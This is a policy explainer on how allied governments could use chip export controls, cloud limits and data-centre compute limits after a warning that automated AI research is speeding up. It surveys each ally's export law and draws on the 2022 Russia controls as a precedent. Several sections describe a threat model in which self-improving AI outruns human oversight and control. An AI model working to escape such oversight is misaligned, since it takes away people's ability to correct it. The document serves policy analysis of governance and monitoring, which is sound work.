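# How allies could coordinate export controls and computing limits after a warning of AI acceleration

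## What is an AI acceleration warning, and what could allies do about one?

An AI acceleration warning is a government's statement, to its allies or to the public, that AI systems are speeding up the development of better AI systems, or soon will. Allies who believed such a warning could respond with export controls, which restrict what leaves a country, and computing limits, which restrict what runs inside it. Both target compute, the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres. Compute is a suitable target because it is physical and expensive, and because only a few countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. No single country controls all of that supply, so allies would need to coordinate.

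An AI acceleration warning concerns AI research automation, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments, finding faults in training runs and choosing what to try next. Such automation is not necessarily alarming, since programmers have used software to write software for decades. The concern is that better systems will do better research, which will produce still better systems, and that this cycle will speed up faster than governments can react.

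### How automation could become an explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The company staff see evidence from inside their companies, but any resulting rule would bind their employers.

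Their argument rests mainly on software. A developer who improves an AI system can use the new version for the next round of research almost immediately, on chips it already has, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

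A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure the net effect with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that better software means proportionally more researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the last. If it is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, high enough for the pace of progress to rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, since two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. They may also overstate the contribution of research,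 because compute was growing fast in the years studied.

Tasks that are hard to automate, training runs that can take three months or more, and a shortage of compute for experiments could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do. This is probably the most useful open question for governments, because compute is the input they know how to restrict.

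### What would prompt a warning

Companies hold most of the evidence because they use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory, standardised reporting. To detect the onset of an explosion, they would track the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of progress, for example how quickly developers cut the compute needed for a given result. To judge how likely an explosion is, officials would also need to know how each company divides its research spending among human staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Reports on incidents with internal systems, and on how a company decides to widen their use, would show whether people still oversee the work. Chan and colleagues say existing rules, including California's and New York's AI safety laws and the EU's code of practice, either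 cover internal use poorly or don't specify indicators.

Even with full reporting, an ally that received a warning would have to judge how likely it was to be correct, because there is no agreed threshold for issuing one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and remains work for the future.

The figures that companies publish today show why that would be hard. As Chan and colleagues report them:

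- Anthropic says that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- Anthropic also says that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.
- OpenAI says that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, including the training and evaluation of future models.
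- Google says that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

Only one company on this list gives figures that show a steep rise, while the other two describe their progress in words. The code figure is also a weak guide to acceleration, because a laboratory can let AI write nearly all its code and still be limited by the speed of its experiments. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring acceleration, and a rise of that size in five months could prompt a warning, though Anthropic measured it on itself. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, cannot complete some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. Overall, they judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it.

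### The British warning of November 2026

The closest real case came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter written the day before by the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Reuters quoted the letter in a report published by The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

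That meets the "soon will" part of the definition of an acceleration warning, but the danger it describes is loss of control, not a rival's breakthrough. A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to slow everyone, including itself, while one that fears a rival's breakthrough has reason to cut off the rival.

According to Politico, as relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He and his team were still working on his proposals the weekend before. The directors may still be right, but an ally would reasonably treat their letter as expert opinion given on request, with its uncertainty plainly marked.

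Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Straits Times listed his principles as control, transparency, independent verification and maximising AI's benefits. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set them out as guardrails: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and promised details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

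None of the four guardrails restricts chips, chip-making tools, cloud services or computing power, and press accounts of the plan report no proposal to restrict them. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, described the plan's aim as internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk, with no intention of halting development. Governments could eventually enforce a limit on risk by limiting computing, but as of early December nobody had publicly proposed doing so.

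IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, a year after the warning, and Politico reports that Burnham himself told MPs this would be too late to agree safeguards. Officials normally settle what a G20 summit will try to agree at preparatory meetings from December to March, so the substance might take shape sooner. The enikos.gr report adds that some in the British government expect technical standards that AI companies would largely police themselves, followed by a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

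In the days that followed, allied governments appear to have made no commitments in response. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported on 4 December that Britain wanted to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The members it would most need had already stated their positions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays the Wall Street Journal.

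Finland and Norway put forward a declaration on human control of AI, which 22 countries, including Australia, adopted in September. It included a proposal for a global oversight regime. Neither the United States nor Britain joined. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said it feared that formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). Allies were therefore already split over whether to have common rules when Burnham gave his warning.

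Meanwhile, separate talks on technology controls focused on China. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in mid-November to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks. The National also mentions a new American measure to curb China's access to chips, which faces opposition in the Netherlands.

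### The four levers

Burnham's compact would place duties on developers. Controls on compute would instead restrict what developers need, and allies have four ways of doing that.

The most familiar option is to restrict the supply of AI chips. A government can require a licence for every chip that meets a published technical description (a list-based control), or require one because of who will receive the chip or what it is for (an end-user or end-use control), and then refuse the licence. Governments can restrict the machines used to make chips in the same way, such as the lithography systems of the Dutch company ASML, along with spare parts and servicing. Withholding these tools limits how many chips a rival can make in later years, but does not take away the chips it already owns.

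Cloud and model access needs separate treatment because nothing passes through customs. With remote access, a company in one country can use the internet to rent chips in another or use an AI model that runs there. Governments could order cloud providers to refuse certain customers or kinds of work. They could also require developers to withhold or guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model.

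The remaining option is to limit how much compute a developer may use in domestic data centres, for what work, and under whose supervision. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that carry out automated AI research, with options to pause particular workloads. Controls on chips and tools mostly affect future compute, while cloud and data-centre limits apply to machines that are already running. This difference may matter a good deal, because a software-driven explosion needs no new hardware.

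### Denial and pacing

The same policies can serve two purposes. Denial measures keep chips, tools, cloud services or models from a rival. Pacing measures are limits that states adopt to slow AI development within their own borders.

Allies could respond with denial or pacing. Denial restricts a rival's computing power, for example by refusing every licence for AI chips bound for a Chinese developer, while laboratories in the allied countries carry on as before. Under pacing, allies could forbid their own developers to raise the capabilities of their systems by more than a set amount in any six months, a limit that Chan and colleagues list among the options. This slows everyone under the rule while a rival outside it keeps its speed.

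Pacing also differs from a pause. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that many in the industry consider an indefinite pause impractical because they assume somebody will eventually build self-improving AI if it can be built. Pacing would add "just enough drag" to get safeguards in place first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin still doubts that they will slow down unprompted. He compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to hold back without assurance that the others will not exploit it, and stock market investors punish any company that does.

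States face much the same problem, which is the main argument for combining the two kinds of measure. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind, and denying chips to rivals protects that lead. Amodei has pushed for both a slowdown and tighter export controls. The combination's weakness is that a rival cut off from chips has no particular reason to believe the leading country will use the time for safety. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals could threaten or take preemptive action if they think one state may turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

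### Why the source of the warning matters

Most of the leading developers are American, so if the US government issued a warning, it could know more and do more than the British government could. It can compel the companies to report, impose pacing measures directly on the laboratories where the acceleration is happening, and offer allies something, such as access to the models, in return for pacing measures of their own.

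Britain has to ask others for most of this. Google DeepMind began in London but belongs to an American company, and according to The National, Britain cannot match the United States or China in compute or number of developers. Britain also depends on others for access to the evidence. In September, Gaydio, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI before release. Later that month, according to mitk.am, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that they posed no threat to American systems. Both accounts are second-hand. If the second is accurate, the United States has already used model access as leverage against Britain, a close ally that later issued the warning.

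Some commentators think Britain could strengthen its position. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough in UnHerd, who suggests building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and greatly expanding British data centres. That would take years. A country can also have influence without hosting leading AI developers. The Netherlands has no company to rival OpenAI, but its objections to a chip measure matter in Washington because it has ASML.

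Allies may question a host state's motives for issuing a warning. Chan and colleagues caution that a badly designed pacing rule could let a government slow every developer except a favoured one, and allies could similarly suspect that a denial measure was meant to protect American companies' lead. A British warning would raise less suspicion of this kind because Britain has fewer leading companies to protect. If Washington asked an ally to give up chip or tool sales, the ally would want to know whether American developers would slow down too.

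## Who controls the supply of AI computing power, and what does each country's law allow?

The United States would have to ask its allies for help because it cannot cut off the supply of AI chips by itself. American companies design most of them, but Taiwan makes them, South Korea supplies much of the memory, and the Netherlands, Germany and Japan supply machines that a chip factory cannot easily replace. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before reaching the final customer. A government could demand a licence at any of these crossings, but most would give it little leverage over the buyer because most suppliers can be replaced.

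### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The US government can therefore block most sales by restricting whom a few American companies may supply.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia and its American rival AMD. The chips then go to companies such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States for packaging and testing (Yeh, 2026, *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience*). Taiwan could stop production of nearly all new AI chips, including American designs, but this would do enormous damage to an industry that Taiwanese people call the "sacred mountain" protecting the nation.

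An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. The main suppliers include SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, which has roughly half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the broader class of working memory. Chinese AI chips depend on this memory too. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

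The factories need chip-making tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on leading chips. ASML relies on optical components from the German company Carl Zeiss, so Germany could hold up ASML's machines by restricting exports of those components. Japan makes many of the other tools. About half of its chip-tool sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, so cutting off those sales would hurt both Chinese factories and Japanese companies.

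Most finished chips end up in American data centres. The United States had 5,427 data centres of all kinds in Stanford's count, more than ten times as many as any other country. Once chips are installed, the host government doesn't need export law to control them, because they are on its own territory.

Taiwan and South Korea could interrupt production of new chips, whereas Dutch, German and Japanese measures would mainly prevent chip factories from expanding or improving. Refusing to supply spare parts and servicing would also affect existing factories.

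### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone. By its October 2026 figures, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries, including allies, share the remaining 18% or so.

Other counts give somewhat different numbers because they measure different things. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch and Federal Reserve data, puts the shares at 75% for the United States, 15% for China, under 5% for the European Union and 5% for everyone else. An earlier Epoch AI count gave similar American and Chinese shares as of May 2025, but it covered clusters of AI chips, not every chip sold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that two countries control about 90% of the computing power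 behind the most advanced models.

Ownership of AI computing power is as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The allies other than the United States get their influence from what they supply, because most of the world's AI computing power would keep running as before even if they all limited their own data centres.

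China's share is the least certain figure and the one that matters most for denial. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, but describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Stanford's estimate of the world total is 17.1 million. ChinaTalk's figure includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, which other counts may assign to the host country. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

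These stocks go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old. If a country lost access to new chips, its share of the world total would shrink fast.

### Four legal tools and one long reach

To stop a sale, a government needs a legal basis. Allen and Goldston add services controls to the list-based, end-user and end-use controls already described, and explain how the United States uses all four:

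- List-based controls rest on a list that the US Commerce Department keeps. In October 2022 it added entries for high-performance chips and the tools and software used to make them.
- End-user controls work mainly through Commerce's Entity List, which includes Huawei and the Chinese toolmaker Naura.
- End-use controls can reach items that are on no list. American ones used to concern weapons of mass destruction, but since October 2022 they have also covered the production of advanced chips in China.
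- A services control covers what people do, even when they ship nothing. An American engineer needs a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if all the equipment there is foreign.

How strict an export control is depends partly on how officials decide licence applications. American officials generally presume they will refuse licences for controlled chips going to China, which makes the licence requirement a ban in practice. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan's controls on chip-making tools would not include such a presumption, so two countries with identical control lists could still allow very different sales.

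The United States can also apply its controls to all buyers in a single country. Before October 2022, it restricted chip sales in China only to customers linked to the military, and shell companies bought chips on the military's behalf. The October 2022 rules therefore covered sales of high-end AI chips to any buyer in China. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the United States has since introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for subsidiaries of American companies.

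Export law ordinarily governs goods that leave a country's territory. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to an item made abroad if the item, or the equipment that made it, is the direct product of American technology or software. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools can therefore need an American licence to be shipped from Taiwan to China.

In December 2024 the United States extended the rule further, to certain foreign chip-making tools that contain any amount of "U.S.-origin" integrated circuits. Because that term includes any chip manufactured with American machines, Allen and Goldston conclude that almost every chip in the world qualifies. A Korean machine containing an ordinary controller chip could fall under American law.

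The rule has worked, though imperfectly. In 2020 TSMC stopped doing business with Huawei to comply with American controls, and Huawei's revenue fell 23% between 2019 and 2021. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip, and The Wire China reported that a Chinese design company had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them on to Huawei. Extraterritorial law still depends on foreign manufacturers finding out who their chips are really for.

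Japan's experience shows what happens without such a rule. In July 2019 it began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals used by chipmakers. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

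### What each ally's law allows

Allen and Goldston's survey is still the best guide to allies' legal powers, but it describes the law as of March 2025 and omits Britain, which issued the warning in November 2026. The table summarizes the survey and updates the EU row from National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. The entries for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan describe the law in early 2025.

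| | List-based controls beyond the international lists | End-user controls | End-use controls | Services controls | Equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including for a single country | Yes, the Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and advanced chip production in China | WMD and advanced chip production in China | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, since 2025, for items its members have agreed to control | No, sanctions only | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses | No |
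| Netherlands | Yes, but not for a single country | No, sanctions only | EU rules | EU rules | No |
| Germany | Yes, but not for a single country | No, sanctions only | EU rules | EU rules | No |
| Japan | Yes, but not for a single country | Yes, a list tied to WMD and certain military uses | WMD | WMD | No |
| South Korea | Probably, since August 2024, for items that partners control | A list based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD | No |
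| Taiwan | Yes, with special rules for China on 12 categories of chip-making equipment | Yes, its own entity list | WMD | None | No |

Every government in the table can put a chip or a tool on a control list, though South Korea only recently gained the power to go beyond the international lists. The legal gaps are in controls based on the buyer or the intended use. As of March 2025, no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had.

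The same gap would matter after an acceleration warning. Suppose an ally wanted to stop a shipment of chips that the buyer planned to use for automated AI research, but the chips were too weak to be on any control list. In most of these countries, end-use rules cover weapons and certain military uses, but not AI research. Officials would have to argue that the research served one of the covered purposes, or add the chips to a list and control their export to every buyer.

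#### How the EU and its members divide the power

The European Commission updates Annex I, the list of controlled items that binds all member states, but it can add only items that the member states have already committed to control. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two months. National authorities decide on individual licences, so in principle a government could require a licence for an item, as EU law obliges it to, and then approve every application.

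Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which governs goods with both civilian and military uses, also lets individual member states control exports of items not on the EU's list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 to require licences for chip-making tools. Spain, France, Germany and Italy introduced national controls between 2023 and early 2025. Controls can differ between member states because the EU publishes the national lists but cannot require other members to adopt them.

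The EU can target a country or a company only through sanctions, which need unanimous agreement in the Council. It took this route against Russia, but a single member could block a similar measure against China.

The EU's common list has become more useful since the CSIS survey, which quoted the Commission's admission that it lacked the legal means to adopt uniform controls at EU level. In May 2025 member states confirmed commitments outside the international consensus, and the EU used them to list quantum computers and very powerful chips. The latest update, which took effect on 20 November 2026, covers more AI hardware. The 2025 entry covered chips rated at least 6,000 on a standard measure of peak computing power. The new one covers data-centre chips rated as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. The update also adds equipment for EUV lithography, some deposition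 and wafer-cleaning tools, and the related software.

Even so, the update took seven months. Member states informed the Commission of their new commitments on 15 April 2026, and the Commission announced the list in September. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reported then that a two-month period for objections still had to run. This was an annual revision of hundreds of technical entries, not an emergency measure, so it is weak evidence of how fast the EU could move under pressure. But the normal procedure includes the two months for objections whatever the subject.

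A standing authorisation lets exporters who meet its conditions send most listed goods to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Britain and the United States without an individual licence. Exports to other destinations, including China, face closer scrutiny, although the list of controlled goods does not name China. The authorisation also does not cover South Korea or Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chip factories are.

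#### The Netherlands and Germany

Dutch law refers directly to the EU list and to Article 9, so a minister can add tools by regulation. The government did so in June 2023, extended the controls to more lithography machines in September 2024, and added measuring and testing equipment from April 2025. Under this policy, which the government insists is "country-neutral", officials judge each application by the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. They can therefore refuse a Chinese customer without a rule that mentions China.

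Germany has a second legal basis in its own Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which permits controls to protect essential security interests, public order or foreign relations. When Allen and Goldston wrote, Germany's national list contained 20 items outside the international agreements. German officials told them that a restriction on one country would have to take the form of sanctions. Germany has been hesitant to use the powers it has. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that American officials had asked a reluctant German government to stop Zeiss components from reaching China.

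#### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's 1949 foreign trade act lets the government control exports it considers a threat to international peace and security. The trade ministry used the act to control exports of 23 types of chip-making tool in 2023 and proposed controls on 21 more items in January 2025. Japan's end-user list is narrower than the American one, but officials told Allen and Goldston that the ministry planned a second list for organisations that might divert goods to military use.

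South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to allow export licence requirements only for items on the lists of the four main international regimes. An amendment of August 2024 added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which potentially lets Seoul match controls adopted by a smaller group of countries. By March 2025 Seoul had not used that power for advanced chip technology, and Washington had applied its foreign direct product rule to Korean memory and tools on the ground that South Korea had no equivalent controls. A separate South Korean industrial secrets law requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 listed technologies.

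Taiwan is the only ally in the survey with some China-specific controls, which cover wafer-making equipment. It also screens investment in Chinese chip plants and reviews travel to China by employees who work on core technologies. These measures leave gaps too. A Taiwanese research institute found in August 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain had used Taiwanese engineers to design controlled AI chips remotely, without moving anyone to China.

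#### Which powers would need new law

None of the governments in the table would need a new statute to put AI chips or tools on a list, at least if South Korea reads its amendment broadly. Most of them would probably need legislation to create an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. It seems the EU would also need legislation to create a counterpart to the Entity List, unless all the governments agreed to use sanctions instead.

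Controls on services depend on how each country interprets its existing law. Allied laws already restrict help with weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the United States decided that supporting advanced chip production in China could count as such help, but its allies have not done so. Allen and Goldston call this a political choice. They report that allied officials made a similar change after Russia invaded Ukraine, using existing powers for measures they had thought would require new laws.

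CSIS concludes that allies have most or all of the authority they need, and mainly lack the will to use it and the staff to enforce it. The claim about will is plausible, given how the Dutch and Japanese used existing laws in 2023. But CSIS is an American think tank that wants allies to do more, and some allies lack important powers. If an ally can only control exports of listed items, it can stop a shipment from its own ports, but its companies can still supply the same customer from a factory abroad. Staffing also limits enforcement. The US export control bureau's 2024 budget of $222 million was almost twice what Germany planned for its export office in 2025, and the American bureau still struggled with outdated systems.

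### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to keep strategic goods from the communist bloc. Washington pressed its allies to enforce the rules. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had supplied the Soviet Union with precision milling machines for submarine propellers. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan overhauled its export law and founded a centre to help companies comply. Much of the system Japan used to restrict exports of chip-making tools in 2023 dates from that scandal.

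The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM but, under its founding document, is not to be directed against any state or group of states. Its members agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods, and each applies them through its own law. Russia is a member, but China is not.

Members usually add items once a year and only by consensus, so any member can block an entry. Even an entry that nobody opposes in principle can take up to three years. The European Commission has said that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies. A proposal to control AI chips because of an acceleration warning would also need Russia's consent, and Russia would have good reason to refuse if the allies meant to keep the chips from its partners.

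Wassenaar is still useful because it gives dozens of countries a shared technical vocabulary and a legal foundation for licences, but it is the wrong body for decisions that must be made quickly or that target a rival.

### How allies went around the veto

By 2024 several governments had found a simpler method, sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded countries agree on a technical description outside the formal Wassenaar process, and each then adopts it under its own national law. This gives Russia no say and requires no treaty.

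The clearest example concerns quantum computers and other advanced items, including chip-making equipment and industrial 3D printing. On 17 July 2024 Germany added items to its national list, including tools for inspecting and etching silicon wafers, and officials told Allen and Goldston that the aim was to align with American controls. The United States published its own rule on 6 September. Japan restricted certain electron microscopes and technology for an advanced type of transistor the same month, and the Netherlands announced controls on quantum technology, semiconductors and industrial 3D printing in October. The packages overlapped but were not identical, and the public dates don't show how long officials had been negotiating beforehand.

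The American rule gave other countries a reason to adopt equivalent controls. It created 18 new list entries and took effect immediately, although companies had until 5 November to comply with some of the quantum requirements, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies*. The licence requirement applied worldwide, including to allies. The Commerce Department also introduced an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that let companies ship a listed item without a licence to any country with an equivalent control on that item.

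According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, close partners that did not qualify for the exception still needed a licence but could expect to get one. China and Russia could expect a refusal, and officials judged the remaining countries case by case. Eligibility depended on the item, so a country that matched the quantum controls could still need licences for semiconductor tools. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* lists close Western European allies, Australia and Japan as the first eligible countries.

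This resembles the exemptions that Washington gave allies who joined its controls on Russia in 2022. The mechanism suits countries that move at different speeds, because each can join when its own law is ready and benefit at once. But it appeals only to countries that want American goods on the list, and a waived licence does little to make up for the large sales to China that a country's companies would lose. Quantum computers were an easier case than chip-making tools and AI chips, because few companies sold many of them to China.

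## How did allies impose export controls on Russia within days in 2022?

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Commerce Department put strict new export controls into force and exempted 32 countries that had promised similar ones. The European Union adopted its controls the next day, Britain's took effect on 1 March and Japan's main ban on 18 March. American and European officials had been building a working relationship on export controls since the previous autumn and negotiated most of the package before the invasion, so this doesn't show that allies can act within days of a surprise.

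### The months of preparation

The United States and the EU launched their Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 to coordinate policy. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, they set up a working group on export controls. Its tasks were fairly routine, such as comparing how each side assessed risks, decided licences and enforced its rules.

The group also heard from companies at a joint event on 27 October 2021. Firms said they preferred joint controls to unilateral ones and wanted American and EU policy to match. They also complained that the reach of American law into Europe discouraged EU companies from working with American ones (Kendler 2022, *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department when Russia invaded, said her team had these complaints in mind when it designed the exemption.

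The allies then warned Russia publicly. EU leaders addressed the threat from Russia in December, and on 24 January the Council warned of "massive consequences and severe costs" if Russia attacked, according to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022). Washington made similar threats. In *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*, Boak (2022) reported for the Associated Press that EU members had been consulting one another for months, and that as early as January an EU diplomat had outlined possible penalties, including an export ban.

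Drafting was probably well advanced by mid-February. On 3 February the Commerce Department reorganised and renamed its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Akin Gump advised anyone preparing for new controls on Russia to review the reorganised rules. The final Russia rule's docket number is 220215-0048. The first six digits appear to be a date, which would mean officials had registered the rule by 15 February, nine days before the invasion.

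The hardest bargaining also took place in February. Kendler and Treasury colleagues travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin. Her deputy, Matthew Borman, spent the following week in Brussels settling the remaining issues. They held remote talks with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

EU officials later gave the council much of the credit. Takayama (2022), in *International Alignments for the Export Controls on Russia*, quotes the European Commission's Valdis Dombrovskis, who believed the response "would not have been as fast and smooth" without the trust the council had built. Dombrovskis had helped to run the council, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. Takayama, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, notes that the Indo-Pacific allies had no comparable body for export controls and suggests this may be why the region found it hard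 to lead. Japan's main ban did take effect three weeks after the EU adopted its own, though Japanese procedure could also explain the gap.

### How officials overcame reluctance

The talks in European capitals often ran for six hours, according to Boak. Some European governments hesitated because the proposed bans would cost their companies several billion dollars a year in sales to Russia. When the talks deadlocked, the negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. She told her counterparts that they could refuse now, but once Ukrainians were dying "you're not going to want to be a holdout".

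About a month after the invasion, Raimondo said that everyone had signed on before it began, and that the threat of an imminent attack drove both the agreement and its speed. The administration had a strong incentive to present the effort as a success, but public statements partly support her account. WorldECR's *World ramps up sanctions as Putin’s onslaught on Ukraine begins* (2022), a trade journal's summary from 25 February, quotes the White House as saying that the EU, Australia, Japan, Canada, New Zealand and Britain had "already communicated their plans for parallel actions". The Commerce Department could hardly have named all of them in a rule that took effect on the day of the invasion without earlier assurances.

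"Everyone" may be too strong, however. On 25 February the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, still said his government would consider concrete responses after assessing the situation in other countries. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries. The allies had probably agreed on the main contents of the controls and made political commitments, but several still had to write the law.

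One major measure, the freeze on the Russian central bank's foreign assets, did not go through these talks. Two American officials told Boak that they had kept the idea from the allies until the invasion began, for fear that Russia would move its money. Once the bombing started, the Europeans agreed almost immediately. The freeze left Russia unable to use about half of its more than $600 billion in reserves.

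A shock on that scale can produce agreement in days, even if allies have not negotiated beforehand. But a freeze is a fairly simple instruction to a few financial institutions, while an export ban needs a list of goods, a set of exceptions and customs officers who can apply both.

### From the invasion to a coalition of 34

The American rule of 24 February, *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), required a licence to send Russia any item in seven of the ten categories of the American control list, including electronics, computers, telecommunications, lasers and aircraft parts. Officials would refuse nearly all applications, with exceptions for needs such as flight safety and humanitarian aid. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control agency, also put 49 Russian military buyers under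 tighter restrictions through its Entity List.

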